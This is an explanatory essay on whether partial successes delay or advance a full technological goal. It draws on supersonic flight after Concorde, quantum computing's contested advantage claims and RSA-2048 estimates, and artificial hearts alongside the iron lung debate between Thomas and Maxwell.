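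Boom's small demonstrator, the XB-1, broke the sound barrier in January 2025. In February it used Mach cutoff to make what the company calls a "boomless cruise" flight, which Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) cites as evidence that the method works. It is decent evidence, since the bending of the waves depends mostly on speed and weather rather than aircraft size. But an airline would need the method to work on a timetable, whatever the weather.

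Mach cutoff also gives up much of the speed advantage. An ordinary airliner cruises at about Mach 0.85. On the 4,000 km between New York and Los Angeles, cruising at Mach 1.15 would save a little over an hour, while Mach 1.7 would save more than two hours but send a boom to the ground.

NASA is testing the second approach with the X-59, a research aircraft with a long, thin nose and no passenger seats. Its shape is meant to stop shock waves from merging, so that people below hear a soft thump. It first flew on 28 October 2025 and first exceeded the speed of sound on 5 June 2026, at Mach 1.1. An F-15 flew alongside, and the F-15's booms drowned out any sound from the X-59 (NASA, 2026). A week later the X-59 reached its target of Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet (Cameron, 2026, *NASA's experimental quiet supersonic plane passes another critical milestone*). By the end of October it had flown at Mach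 1.53 (Ryan, 2026, *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida*).

The X-59 has therefore reached the right speed, as military jets did decades ago, but it has not yet been shown to be quiet. OKDiario's *NASA's silent X-59 breaks the sound barrier for the first time* reports that NASA expects about 75 decibels of perceived loudness, compared with more than 100 for Concorde. By the rule of thumb that a drop of ten decibels halves loudness, the X-59 would be less than a fifth as loud as Concorde. Ryan's (2026) *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft* reports that NASA took ownership of the aircraft from its builder, Lockheed Martin, on 18 November, with the acoustic tests still to come. After those tests, NASA plans to fly it over several American communities, ask people what they heard, and give the results to regulators.

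The US is changing its rules before those results exist. In June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the FAA to repeal the 1973 ban by 3 December, as National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains. The FAA missed the deadline and published only a proposal, on 2 July 2026, although the Adam Smith Institute article treats the order as having lifted the ban. At the end of October, TecnoAndroid's *Boom Supersonic, United dubita del debutto di Overture nel 2029* (2026) still described the new rule as a proposal.

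The FAA's proposed rule would replace the speed limit with a noise limit. According to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026), an operator could fly supersonically over land after showing that the boom raises the pressure at the surface by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, about one-eighteenth of Concorde's figure. The limit would also cover *secondary booms*, which travel upwards and then bend back down far from the aircraft. Mondaq's *Enabling Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026) explains that operators could use measurements or models to show that they comply.

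The FAA's proposed limit suits Mach cutoff better than it suits the X-59's approach. At Mach 1.4 some pressure wave will normally reach the ground, and how loud it seems depends on how abruptly the pressure rises as well as how much. People might accept a thump that the limit would forbid. The FAA calls the limit an interim standard, so NASA's surveys could still affect a later one.

Before an airline could start flying, the FAA would have to finish its rule on cruising and also set noise standards for take-off and landing. It aims to do both by mid-2027. The House of Representatives passed a bill in March 2026 that would require the FAA to allow flights whose boom does not reach the ground. The Senate had not yet voted on it at the end of June, according to Free Times.

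### Boom's Overture

Boom's planned airliner, Overture, is the closest thing Concorde has to a successor, but it has never flown. Its figures in the table are design targets. *Concorde nie doczeka się duchowego następcy. Będzie turbina dla centrów danych* (Spider's Web, 2026) rightly distinguishes these from measured performance.

| | Concorde | Overture (planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Cruising speed | Mach 2.02 | Mach 1.7 |
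| Seats | About 100 | 64–80 |
| Range | About 7,000 km | About 7,870 km |
| Fares | Above first class | Similar to business class |
| Aircraft | 14 in airline service | 130 orders and pre-orders |

Overture would be slower and smaller than Concorde and, like Concorde, could not fly nonstop from Los Angeles to Tokyo. The main improvements would be lower fares and a larger fleet. If Boom delivered all 130 aircraft, they would have at most 10,400 seats, several times what Concorde offered but far too few to make supersonic flight the ordinary way to travel imagined in the 1960s. The orders are also less firm than they look. United, American Airlines and Japan Airlines have paid non-refundable deposits, but the amounts are undisclosed, and the airlines can complete their purchases only once a certified aircraft exists.

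The engine is the largest obstacle. XB-1 flew on second-hand military engines. Boom first ran the core of its own engine on 21 November 2026, briefly and on the second attempt. The core compresses air, burns fuel in it and drives a turbine, but it lacks the large fan that would provide most of the thrust. Boom expects to test a complete engine around the middle of 2027.

To pay for this work, Boom plans to sell a version of the engine as a gas turbine to power data centres. Its first customer, Crusoe, had ordered 29 turbines for $1.25 billion, but the deal collapsed in September. Boom's airliner factory in North Carolina, built in 2024, is largely idle, according to TecnoAndroid.

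Boom officially planned to begin passenger service with its Overture airliner in 2029. In March 2026, Scott Kirby, the head of United, put the odds of Overture ever entering service at 50%, and in October he said that it would not do so in 2029. A few days later Boom's founder, Blake Scholl, conceded that it might come "a year or two later than we hoped". Pirie expects supersonic passengers to cross the Atlantic again in the early to mid-2030s. Even on Scholl's timetable, the gap between Concorde's last flight and Overture's first passenger service would be about as long as Concorde's time in service.

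## Which parts of the quantum computing goal have been met?

Many firsts in quantum computing are less secure than Concorde's achievement of carrying passengers faster than sound, which still stands although the aircraft was withdrawn. The quantum firsts depend on a comparison with ordinary computers, and programmers keep finding faster ways to do the same tasks on ordinary computers.

An ordinary, or *classical*, computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A *qubit* can be in a combination of 0 and 1, with a number called an amplitude for each. A set of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, one for every possible string of n bits, so 53 qubits have about 9 quadrillion. A quantum computer changes these amplitudes with a series of simple operations called gates, most of which act on one or two qubits.

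Reading the qubits gives one string of n bits, and the chance of getting a particular string is the square of the size of its amplitude. A quantum computer therefore cannot try every answer and print the best one. The gates have to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up, and people know how to do this for only some problems.

### Noise and error correction

Heat, stray fields and imperfect gates all disturb qubits. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, explain that most of the damage consists of two kinds of error. A *bit flip* turns 0 into 1 or the reverse, and a *phase flip* changes the sign between the two parts of a combination. Without correction, a machine can run perhaps thousands of operations before errors spoil the result, but breaking a standard encryption key takes billions.

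Error correction spreads the information of one *logical qubit* over many *physical qubits*. Repeated measurements of additional qubits check whether the qubits around them are still consistent with one another, without reading the information itself, and a classical computer works out which errors probably occurred. The *code distance*, d, is the smallest number of physical errors that can corrupt the logical qubit undetected. In the most studied scheme, the surface code, a logical qubit needs d² physical qubits to hold the information and another d² − 1 for the checks.

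If the physical error rate p is below a threshold p_th, the logical error rate p_L falls roughly as

p_L ∝ (p / p_th)^((d+1)/2)

Each increase of two in the distance divides the logical error rate by the same number, the *error suppression factor*. *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) notes that the logical error rate falls exponentially with distance, while the number of physical qubits grows only with the square of the distance. If the physical error rate is above the threshold, adding qubits raises the logical error rate instead. A *fault-tolerant* quantum computer stays below the threshold and corrects errors throughout a long calculation.

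### What the full goal requires

The physicist Richard Feynman proposed in 1981 that quantum machines could simulate quantum physics, and in 1994 Peter Shor found a way for them to factor large numbers. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on the difficulty of factoring. An RSA-2048 key, for example, contains the 2,048-bit product of two secret prime numbers.

Shor's algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. Pappalardo and colleagues give a small example with N = 77:

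1. Pick another number, such as 18, and divide its successive powers by 77. The remainders are 18, 16, 57 and so on, and they first return to 1 at the 30th power, so the period is 30.
2. Halve the period. The 15th power of 18 leaves a remainder of 43.
3. Find the largest number that divides both 43 − 1 and 77, which is 7, and the largest that divides both 43 + 1 and 77, which is 11. These are the factors of 77.

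Some starting numbers fail, such as 15, whose period of 5 is odd, so the user has to pick another. Classical computers can do every step quickly except finding the period. A quantum computer calculates the remainders for a combination of all the exponents at once, then makes the amplitudes interfere so that the likely readings reveal the period.

The full goal is a programmable machine that outperforms classical computers, corrects its own errors, and solves problems that people care about at a price worth paying. Factoring an RSA-2048 key would test most of these requirements. No known classical method can do it in a reasonable time, though nobody has proved that such a method is impossible. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors.

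### D-Wave's annealers

In 2011, the Canadian company D-Wave started selling quantum machines called *annealers*. The user describes a problem so that its best answer matches the lowest-energy arrangement of the qubits, and the machine slowly changes the conditions until the qubits settle into a low-energy state. Recent models have thousands of qubits, and customers have tried them on scheduling and similar problems.

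D-Wave's annealers met the goal of a working product long before other quantum machines had more than a few qubits. But they do not run the sequences of gates in Shor's algorithm or correct their errors as a fault-tolerant machine must. If the full goal includes factoring, an annealer is closer to a partial substitute for the intended machine than to a weak version of it, because adding more qubits of this kind would not make it able to break RSA.

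The advantage of quantum computers over classical ones is also in dispute. *QSim-Arena* (2026), which presents a system for tracking the best quantum and classical simulation methods, lists an annealing experiment on up to 567 qubits among those whose claimed advantage has narrowed as classical methods improved.

### Google's 2019 claim

In 2019 Google announced "quantum supremacy", meaning that a programmable quantum computer had done something no classical computer practically could. Most researchers now call this *quantum advantage*. Its Sycamore chip had 53 working qubits. According to *Google Quantum AI's Quest for Error-Corrected Quantum Computers* (2024), the chip finished its task in 200 seconds, and Google estimated that Summit, then the leading supercomputer, would need about 10,000 years.

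The task was *random circuit sampling*. The researchers chose gates at random, then ran them many times, reading out a string of bits each time. A computer succeeds if it produces strings with roughly the right frequencies. The strings have no practical use, but the task suits a small, noisy chip and is very hard for a classical computer.

Sycamore's largest circuits had 20 cycles, with 430 two-qubit gates and 1,113 one-qubit gates. *Superconducting Quantum Computing* (2020) gives a fidelity of 0.2%, which means, roughly, that one string in 500 came from the intended calculation and the rest were noise. Small errors are enough to cause this. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, puts the error rates at about 0.6% for a two-qubit gate and 4% for reading a qubit. The chance that every two-qubit gate and every reading works is then

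0.994^430 × 0.96^53 ≈ 0.9%

and errors in the one-qubit gates reduce it further. Noise was also why Sycamore could not run more than 20 cycles, according to *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021).

IBM, which had built the Summit supercomputer, objected almost immediately. Google had assumed that Summit could not store all 9 quadrillion amplitudes, because they would not fit in its working memory. In *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits* (2019), IBM's researchers pointed out that the amplitudes would fit on Summit's disks. They estimated that Summit could then calculate every amplitude "in a matter of days", with high fidelity rather than 0.2%, but they did not run the simulation.

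In 2021 three researchers, Pan, Chen and Zhang, simulated Sycamore's circuit on conventional hardware. They represented the circuit as a network of small tables of numbers and multiplied the tables together in an efficient order. Because Sycamore's output was noisy, they could also accept a less accurate simulation. Cutting a link in the network reduces the computation needed but halves the fidelity, so eight cuts left a fidelity of 1/256, or about 0.4%, still higher than Sycamore's. The run took about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors (GPUs), according to *Quantum Advantage* (2026), a review of such methods. *Quantum Advantage* calls this a "weak refutation" because the simulation was slower than the chip, although Pan and his colleagues argued that a large enough supercomputer would need only a few dozen seconds.

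Classical machines overtook Sycamore in 2024. *Leapfrogging Sycamore* (2024) reported sampling seven times faster than the chip with 1,432 GPUs.

| Year | Classical method | Time | Compared with Sycamore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Google's estimate for Summit | 10,000 years | 1.6 billion times slower |
| 2019 | IBM's estimate for Summit | Days | About 1,000 times slower |
| 2021 | Simulation on 512 GPUs | About 15 hours | 270 times slower |
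| 2024 | Simulation on 1,432 GPUs | Under Sycamore's time | 7 times faster |

### How a better algorithm withdraws a first

Let q be the time a quantum computer took on a task, and c(t) the shortest time in which anyone at date t knows how to do the same task on a classical computer. The claimed advantage holds only while

q < c(t)

Once the experiment is over, q is fixed, but c(t) can only fall. An experiment can therefore lose its advantage without any change to the machine or its results. Later calculations confirmed that Sycamore had performed as well as Google said, but Google had underestimated what classical computers could do.

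The meaning of a fall in c(t) depends on its cause. If classical hardware becomes faster, the quantum computer was ahead at first and then lost its lead. If someone finds a better algorithm that would have run on the old hardware, the original claim was too strong when it was made, although nobody could have known. Both causes apply to Sycamore. Summit had about 27,000 GPUs. If they were as fast as the 512 used in 2021, and the work could be divided evenly, Summit could have run the 2021 method in about 17 minutes. Sycamore would still have been ahead in 2019, but by a factor of five rather than over a billion.

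This complicates the latest-date rule, because the date when engineers met the requirement "outperforms classical computers" can change years later. A historian who no longer accepts 2019 has to look at the experiments that followed. In 2021 a Chinese team ran a similar task on 56 qubits in 1.2 hours and estimated in *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* that the best supercomputer would need at least eight years. Hangleiter thinks a simulation of that experiment is within reach, because researchers have estimated that it would take a few days on thousands of GPUs. Google and the Chinese team later ran larger versions, and the company Quantinuum ran sampling experiments with much higher fidelity on 56 and then 98 trapped ions. As far as Hangleiter knows, nobody has simulated any of these later experiments at the reported quality.

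Hangleiter concludes that quantum computers have achieved an advantage, but when he informally asked other researchers in the field, fewer than half agreed. Many had dismissed the idea after the simulation of Sycamore and had not followed the later experiments. A better reason for doubt is that nobody can calculate the correct frequencies in the hardest experiments, so researchers infer the fidelity from smaller or simpler circuits. Hangleiter answers that several independent ways of inferring it agree, which is how physicists usually establish results they cannot observe directly. His argument is persuasive for the narrow claim that quantum computers have an advantage on this task, which he calls "(nearly) useless".

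### Willow and Quantum Echoes

In December 2024 Google reported progress on error correction with Willow, a 105-qubit chip. Its researchers stored one logical qubit in surface codes of distance 3, 5 and 7. Each step up in distance cut the error rate by a factor of about 2.14. At distance 7, which used 101 physical qubits, the logical qubit had an error about once every 700 rounds of correction and lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip.

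Engineers had wanted for decades to see added qubits make information safer, and Willow showed this. But Willow only stored the information, and its error suppression factor of 2.14 is low. If that factor stayed the same at larger sizes, an error rate of one in a million per round would require distance 27, or about 1,460 physical qubits per logical qubit. A rate of one in ten billion would require distance 51, or about 5,200 physical qubits. Better physical qubits would increase the suppression factor and so reduce these numbers.

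Google also claimed that Willow took under five minutes to do a sampling task that would take a supercomputer 10^25 years. *The NISQ Trap* (2026), a sceptical history of such demonstrations, objects that within ten months mathematicians had proved a general theorem that classical computers can efficiently simulate noisy random circuits. "Efficiently" here refers to how running time grows with circuit size, and nobody has reproduced Willow's samples. Hangleiter, unlike the theorem, also assumes that engineers will keep reducing the noise per qubit as they build larger machines, as they have so far. If noise stops falling, the sceptics are right about the long run, and only error correction can preserve the advantage.

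In October 2025 Google announced *Quantum Echoes*, which used 65 of Willow's qubits. The researchers ran a circuit forwards, disturbed one qubit, ran the circuit backwards and measured how far the disturbance had spread. The experiment produces a number that another quantum computer can check, unlike random sampling, which gives different strings every time. Google said its chip was 13,000 times faster at this task than a leading supercomputer.

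Google's experiment improved on sampling because it met the requirement of a repeatable answer. Its speed claim is weaker. *The NISQ Trap* points out that Google checked its values against exact answers only up to 40 qubits, and that the claimed 13,000-fold speedup leaves out of the comparison a classical shortcut whose accuracy nobody can verify at 65 qubits.

### The claims of 2026

On 30 July 2026, IBM announced three demonstrations of quantum advantage and challenged others to disprove them (Greene, 2026). Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, said that "we are now firmly in the quantum advantage era" (IBM, 2026).

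In one of the demonstrations, researchers from IBM and the University of Chicago ran a new kind of sampling task whose structure reveals errors. The calculation used 70 qubits in a line and 70 layers of two-qubit gates. It took about 16 minutes, and the team showed that its fidelity was at least 28%, far above Sycamore's 0.2%.

In August, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) simulated IBM's experiment in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*. They started at one end of the line of qubits and moved along it, recording what happened at each position over the whole run. This required 2^35 numbers, or about 34 billion, whereas following all 70 qubits forwards in time would have required 2^70. They checked all of IBM's published strings in 37.3 minutes on 256 GPUs, and estimated that producing strings of similar quality would take 10.6 minutes on the same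 machines, less than the quantum computer had needed.

The IBM team responded by joining the ends of the line to make a ring, so a simulation has no end to start from. The revised paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026), reports a circuit with 64 qubits and 73 layers, a fidelity of at least 34.9%, and a running time of 14.5 minutes. Manabe and his colleagues became co-authors, and they calculate that their method cannot practically simulate the ring. One of them works for Nvidia, which sells GPUs, so both sides had a commercial interest in winning. Their agreement is good evidence that this method cannot practically simulate the ring, but it doesn't rule out that a different method could.

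IBM described the original experiment as using 70 "logical qubits", but these are much weaker than the ones Shor's algorithm needs. The machine detected errors without correcting them, and the researchers threw away every run in which it found one. In the revised experiment they kept about one run in 2,600. This works for short calculations, but the chance of an error-free run soon becomes too small as calculations get longer. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that error detection alone cannot scale indefinitely.

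In a second demonstration, which is closer to a useful problem, IBM and Algorithmiq simulated how information moves through an irregular material. IBM (2026) reported that no classical method could still reliably reproduce the results across the full range eight months after the problem appeared on the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public website for such contests. The classical methods also disagreed with one another, so there was no accepted answer to compare with the quantum one. The results stayed stable when the team deliberately varied the noise. This is reasonable evidence that they are correct, but it comes from the companies that made the claim.

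Other results give grounds for caution. *Efficient Classical Simulation of Heuristic Peaked Quantum Circuits* (2026) refuted another claim on the same tracker earlier in the year. QSim-Arena also notes that better classical methods narrowed the quantum advantage claimed for a well-known simulation on 127 superconducting qubits. In September, *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) reported a 61-qubit run that it estimated would take the supercomputer Frontier roughly 110 years, but other groups have had little time to challenge that estimate.

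Quantinuum's 98-qubit sampling and IBM's revised ring are probably the best-supported claims at present. Quantinuum's experiment used more qubits, and researchers have attacked that kind of task for years, while IBM's has a more direct guarantee of fidelity. Neither task is useful in itself.

### How far away is RSA-2048?

In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking an RSA-2048 key would take about 8 hours on a machine with 20 million physical qubits. In May 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, according to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026). He assumed much the same hardware, including a gate error rate of one in a thousand. The reduction came from better algorithms and more efficient ways of storing and correcting logical qubits.

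The smaller machine would also take longer, up to a week instead of 8 hours. Multiplying the number of qubits by the running time gives about 160 million qubit-hours for the 2019 design and up to 168 million for Gidney's 2025 design. The later design may therefore not require much less computing in total.

Several estimates from 2026 are lower still:

| Design | Physical qubits | Running time | Main assumption |
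|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, 0.1% error rate |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Flat grid, 0.1% error rate |
| Pinnacle, 2026 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Each qubit connects to ten others |
| Cat qubits, 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Almost no bit flips |

The newest designs need fewer qubits partly because they assume better ones. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that the Pinnacle machine may be harder to build than a larger machine with simpler connections. The Pinnacle machine also lacks an efficient way to identify which errors occurred.

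The estimate by Pappalardo and colleagues relies on *cat qubits*, a type of superconducting qubit that naturally suppresses bit flips, so the machine has to correct mainly phase flips. To factor RSA-2048 with 22,593 cat qubits, each would have to go about 100 years between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. With only an hour between bit flips, the machine would need about 45,000. Most of the researchers work for Alice & Bob, which develops cat qubits, but they state these conditions openly.

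Estimates for ordinary superconducting qubits may also be too low. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) uses measured error rates instead of the usual assumption. This raises the middle estimate for RSA-2048 to about 4.6 times the usual figure, and the upper end of the 90% range is about forty times the lower end.

Today's machines are still small by comparison. Willow has 105 physical qubits and Quantinuum's machine has 98, while IonQ calls its latest system Superion 256. Even the 22,593 qubits in the cat-qubit design are about 88 times 256, and that design would not work if engineers simply replaced the cat qubits with IonQ's trapped ions.

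Logical qubits give a fairer comparison because a logical circuit does not depend on the type of hardware. To break RSA-2048, the circuit from Pappalardo and colleagues needs 1,433 logical qubits and about 760 million *Toffoli gates*, a resource-intensive three-qubit operation, in each run, and they expect to need nearly ten runs. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes an older circuit that needs about 6,190 logical qubits and 2.7 billion Toffoli gates. Hangleiter expects the machines now under construction to offer about 100 logical qubits and up to a million operations. Pappalardo and colleagues' circuit would take about 14 times as many logical qubits and at least 760 times as many operations per run.

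Pappalardo and colleagues propose a smaller code-breaking problem as an intermediate test, which needs 208 logical qubits. Classical computers can already solve this problem, so passing the test would not demonstrate an advantage over them, but it would require every component of the full RSA calculation. A machine that passed would achieve a weak form of the goal and could be developed to achieve the full one.

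Better classical algorithms make it harder to show that a quantum computer is ahead on a given task. Factoring, however, now requires a smaller machine because quantum algorithms have improved. A forecaster in 2019 who estimated when RSA-2048 would be broken only from how quickly engineers could build 20 million qubits would have missed this improvement.

### Tests of usefulness

The US military research agency DARPA uses a broader test in its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which is assessing whether anyone can build a quantum computer whose "computational value exceeds its cost" by 2033 (DARPA, *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality*, 2026). In an earlier presentation (2025), DARPA separated scientific usefulness, worth more than $10 million, from industrial usefulness, worth more than $1 billion, and listed cracking RSA-2048 as a further milestone.

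This test requires the output to be valuable, which sampling experiments do not, but whether a quantum computer passes also depends on what classical computers can do. If a classical computer can produce the same answer cheaply, few customers will pay for the quantum version. Value is also harder to measure than speed, especially for scientific results that may take years to lead to a product.

DARPA has become more optimistic. In March 2026 Micah Stoutimore, who runs the initiative, said that a machine of this kind by 2033 "now seems likely" (Collins, 2026, *DARPA Launches New QBI Solicitation to Evaluate Utility-Scale Quantum Computing Concepts*). In October the agency moved Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ to the final stage, joining Microsoft and PsiQuantum. The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking* reports that government experts will now test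 hardware instead of reviewing plans. Stoutimore's forecast deserves more weight than a company's because his staff have examined designs from more than 20 firms. But the hardware tests that could contradict it have only begun, and IonQ's will run through 2029.

IBM expects to deliver its first fault-tolerant computer, Starling, in 2029. IBM plans for Starling to run 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits, which would be close to the size of the intermediate code-breaking test but well short of what breaking RSA-2048 requires. If Starling works as planned, it will meet the requirement for error correction years before any machine can break standard encryption. It will also pass DARPA's test only if someone finds a valuable problem that fits on 200 logical qubits and that classical computers cannot solve more cheaply.

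Breaking RSA will probably become less valuable as organisations switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The Vanguard USA reports that the US defence department wants its high-impact systems to switch by 2030, although government auditors found in October that none of 24 major federal agencies had fully prepared. A machine that could factor an RSA-2048 key in the late 2030s might still expose old messages that someone had intercepted and stored, but few important systems might still be vulnerable to it by then.

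## Does a partial success delay the full goal or help to reach it?

A partial success can make the full goal less valuable by meeting part of the need, which leaves people with less reason to pay for the rest. New encryption will similarly make a code-breaking quantum computer less valuable. But a partial success can also bring the full goal closer by earning money and showing engineers what is still missing. Both have happened with the artificial heart.

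### How it can cause delay

A partial substitute usually reaches the easiest patients or customers first. The Institute of Medicine's *Conclusions and Recommendations*, part of a 1991 report to the US government, estimated that 35,000 to 70,000 Americans a year urgently needed mechanical heart support. As many as 10,000 to 20,000 of them had damage to both ventricles and would be candidates for a total artificial heart. An assist pump could in principle serve the others, about 71% of the total at either end of the range.

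Once assist pumps worked, developers of total artificial hearts lost most of their potential market and were left with the patients who are hardest to treat. SynCardia is in roughly this position today. Picard Medical describes the SynCardia heart as a treatment for people with irreversible failure of both ventricles whom a left ventricular assist device (LVAD) alone cannot support.

A partial success can also increase the remaining demand for the full technology. Early left ventricular assist devices kept people alive while they waited for a donor heart but did nothing to increase the number of donors. *The State of Artificial Heart Therapy* (Alnajar and Frazier, 2019) says the only result was a longer waiting list. Dialysis has had a similar effect, since it keeps alive many of the people who would benefit from an implanted kidney.

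Partial successes also compete with the full goal for money and skilled people. A funder will often choose a device that might help patients in three years over one that might help them in fifteen. Engineers who work on assist pumps for a decade have less time to work on total artificial hearts.

A good substitute also raises the standard that the full version has to beat. Even a mediocre permanent artificial heart might have been an improvement when the only alternative was drug treatment, as in the REMATCH trial. Now it would have to compete with the HeartMate 3 for patients whose hearts have failed only on the left side.

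Economists have studied a related pattern called the *sailing-ship effect*. *The 'sailing-ship effect' as a technological principle* (De Liso, Arima and Filatrella, 2021) defines it as the deliberate improvement of an established technology when a competing one appears. The name comes from the nineteenth century, when the threat from steamships supposedly led shipbuilders to make much better sailing ships. If the effect is common, the standard a new technology has to meet will rise just as it becomes a serious competitor.

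Researchers disagree about whether competition from steam spurred improvements in sailing ships, the case that gave the "sailing ship effect" its name. Mendonça (2013), in *The "sailing ship effect"*, reviewed the maritime history and the quantitative evidence and found no sign of it. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023) then ran a new statistical analysis of the contest between sail and steam, which lasted about 60 years, and concluded that the effect was real. They had already built a theory around it, which is a reason for some caution. The effect is hard to establish because shipbuilders could have improved sailing ships for other reasons, such as growing trade or cheaper iron, and performance would have risen in much the same way.

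Quantum computing is a clearer example than the HeartMate 3, since Manabe and his colleagues developed their classical simulation in response to IBM's claim of a quantum advantage. The HeartMate 3's makers were competing mainly with other assist pumps, so they would probably have improved it even if nobody had been working on a total artificial heart. But the developers of total hearts face the higher standard either way.

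### How it can help

Sales of a partial product can pay for work on the full one. This matters most when the remaining work would take longer than ordinary investors will wait. Sales also support suppliers, factories and specialists, which are hard to replace once they are gone, as Boom found when it looked for an engine for its supersonic airliner.

Engineers can also reuse components, and hospitals can reuse skills. A hospital that implants LVADs already has surgeons who can connect a pump to the aorta and nurses who can manage blood-thinning drugs, and it would need both for a permanent artificial heart.

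Wide use of a partial device also shows what is missing. By treating thousands of patients, doctors learned how often the right side of the heart fails after an LVAD operation and how often bacteria follow the driveline into the body, which they could not have learned from bench tests. Developers of total artificial hearts now know which complications they have to avoid.

People trained in one method can also hold a field back, because they may be slow to adopt a better one. This happened with the iron lung, which is central to the main debate about whether partial successes in medicine are worth pursuing.

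### Lewis Thomas on halfway technology

In his 1971 essay *The Technology of Medicine*, the American physician Lewis Thomas divided medical technology into three levels. A 2013 blog post with the same title quotes the essay at length. At the lowest level, doctors support patients through diseases that nobody really understands. The middle level, *halfway technology*, makes up for the damage a disease does, or postpones death, without stopping the disease. At the highest level, which writers on the subject call *definitive technology*, doctors can prevent or cure a disease because researchers understand how it works. Examples include diphtheria vaccines and antibiotics for bacterial infections.

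Thomas put almost every treatment for heart disease at the halfway level, with transplanted and artificial hearts as the "ultimate examples". He called this kind of technology "at the same time highly sophisticated and profoundly primitive". It is expensive, and doctors have to keep using it until someone understands the disease. Among the important diseases that medicine could prevent or cure outright, Thomas could not think of one where cost was a major problem. He therefore wanted governments to spend much more on basic biology.

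Thomas was particularly hostile to the artificial heart. *Have a heart*, a 1973 magazine article by Dixon, quotes him calling it an "essentially hideous engine" and the research "the wrong way to go". Thomas thought that spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the device made sense only if heart disease was an insoluble biological problem. Dixon agreed, and predicted that the mechanical heart would become a worthless antique overnight once doctors could prevent or treat the narrowing of the arteries. More than fifty years later, doctors can treat that narrowing much better, but heart failure is still common, so assist pumps are still needed.

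Thomas used polio as an example, classing the iron lung as a halfway technology and the vaccine that Jonas Salk developed in the 1950s as a definitive one.

### Maxwell's defence of the iron lung

Polio can paralyse the breathing muscles. The iron lung was an airtight tank that enclosed the patient up to the neck. A pump lowered the air pressure inside, which made the chest expand and drew air in through the nose and mouth. When the pressure rose again, the patient breathed out. Philip Drinker and Louis Shaw of Harvard University built the first widely used model in 1928.

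The public came to see the iron lung as a machine in which people either died or spent the rest of their lives. *The Iron Lung* (Maxwell, 1986) compares this image with published medical results. In the most informative study, doctors at Los Angeles County Hospital followed 500 patients for at least two years after they first needed a respirator. Of these, 14% died and 73% were free of all breathing support within six months. The other 13% still needed some help after two years, about half of them only at night. Most patients needed the machine only until their own muscles recovered.

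These results came from an experienced centre in the early 1950s, when doctors also had antibiotics and better techniques. Several studies of the 1931 epidemic in New York found that nearly every patient in an iron lung died. Maxwell also warns that survival rates depended on which patients doctors put in the machine. Some of the 73% might have recovered without it, so it may have saved the lives of fewer than 73% of patients.

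The iron lung also worked badly for *bulbar* polio, in which the virus attacks the lower part of the brain and patients often cannot clear their throats. An early study in Boston found that 18 of 23 patients with paralysed chest muscles survived, but only 7 of 20 with bulbar polio did.

In 1952 a polio epidemic in Copenhagen left one hospital with as many as 70 patients who needed help to breathe at the same time. It had one iron lung and six smaller respirators that fitted over the chest. Two of its doctors, Lassen and Ibsen, borrowed a method from surgery called *positive-pressure ventilation*. Instead of lowering the pressure around the body, they made an opening in the patient's windpipe and pushed air into the lungs by squeezing a bag. This required so many people that the medical school suspended its courses and the students squeezed the bags. Deaths among patients with bulbar polio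 fell from more than 80% to less than 25%.

Engineers then set out to replace the students, and more than a dozen new ventilators appeared in Europe. *Respirator Research at Ham Green Hospital* (1954) describes one that doctors in England developed for patients whom neither the tank nor drainage of the throat could help. The first was a man of 21 who would undoubtedly have died without it, according to the editorial. In this case, engineers had a reason to build the next machine because existing treatments still could not help some patients.

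In most industrial countries, positive-pressure ventilators replaced the iron lung before the vaccine ended polio. The United States was slower to switch. In Europe, anaesthetists provided most breathing care and already used positive pressure in surgery, whereas the American physicians who looked after polio patients knew the iron lung better and were reluctant to change. Their experience with the iron lung, a partial solution, probably delayed the move to a better one by some years.

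Maxwell also traces intensive care to the polio wards, where hospitals first gathered patients, ventilators and specially trained staff in one place. Some European polio centres stayed open after the vaccine arrived and treated people with crushed chests, head injuries and other conditions. *Milestones in the history of neurocritical care* likewise credits the polio epidemics with vital innovations in breathing support.

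Maxwell concluded from this history that technology often comes before scientific understanding and helps to produce it. Steam engines led physicists to thermodynamics, and doctors who wanted to use the iron lung better had to study how the lungs work. He thought Thomas's categories undervalued devices as a source of knowledge, and that funders should judge each technology by its costs, benefits and risks.

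### What Thomas conceded

Thomas (1986), in *Response to James H. Maxwell's Essay, "The Iron Lung"*, conceded the main historical point that the iron lung was practical, saved lives, and led to later advances in breathing support. He had worked on hospital wards in the two decades before the vaccine and said he had never meant to criticise the machine's usefulness. But in the early 1960s he had visited a small group of patients in New York who were completely incapacitated and still on respirators ten or more years after catching polio. He called his admiration for the machine "somewhat ambiguous".

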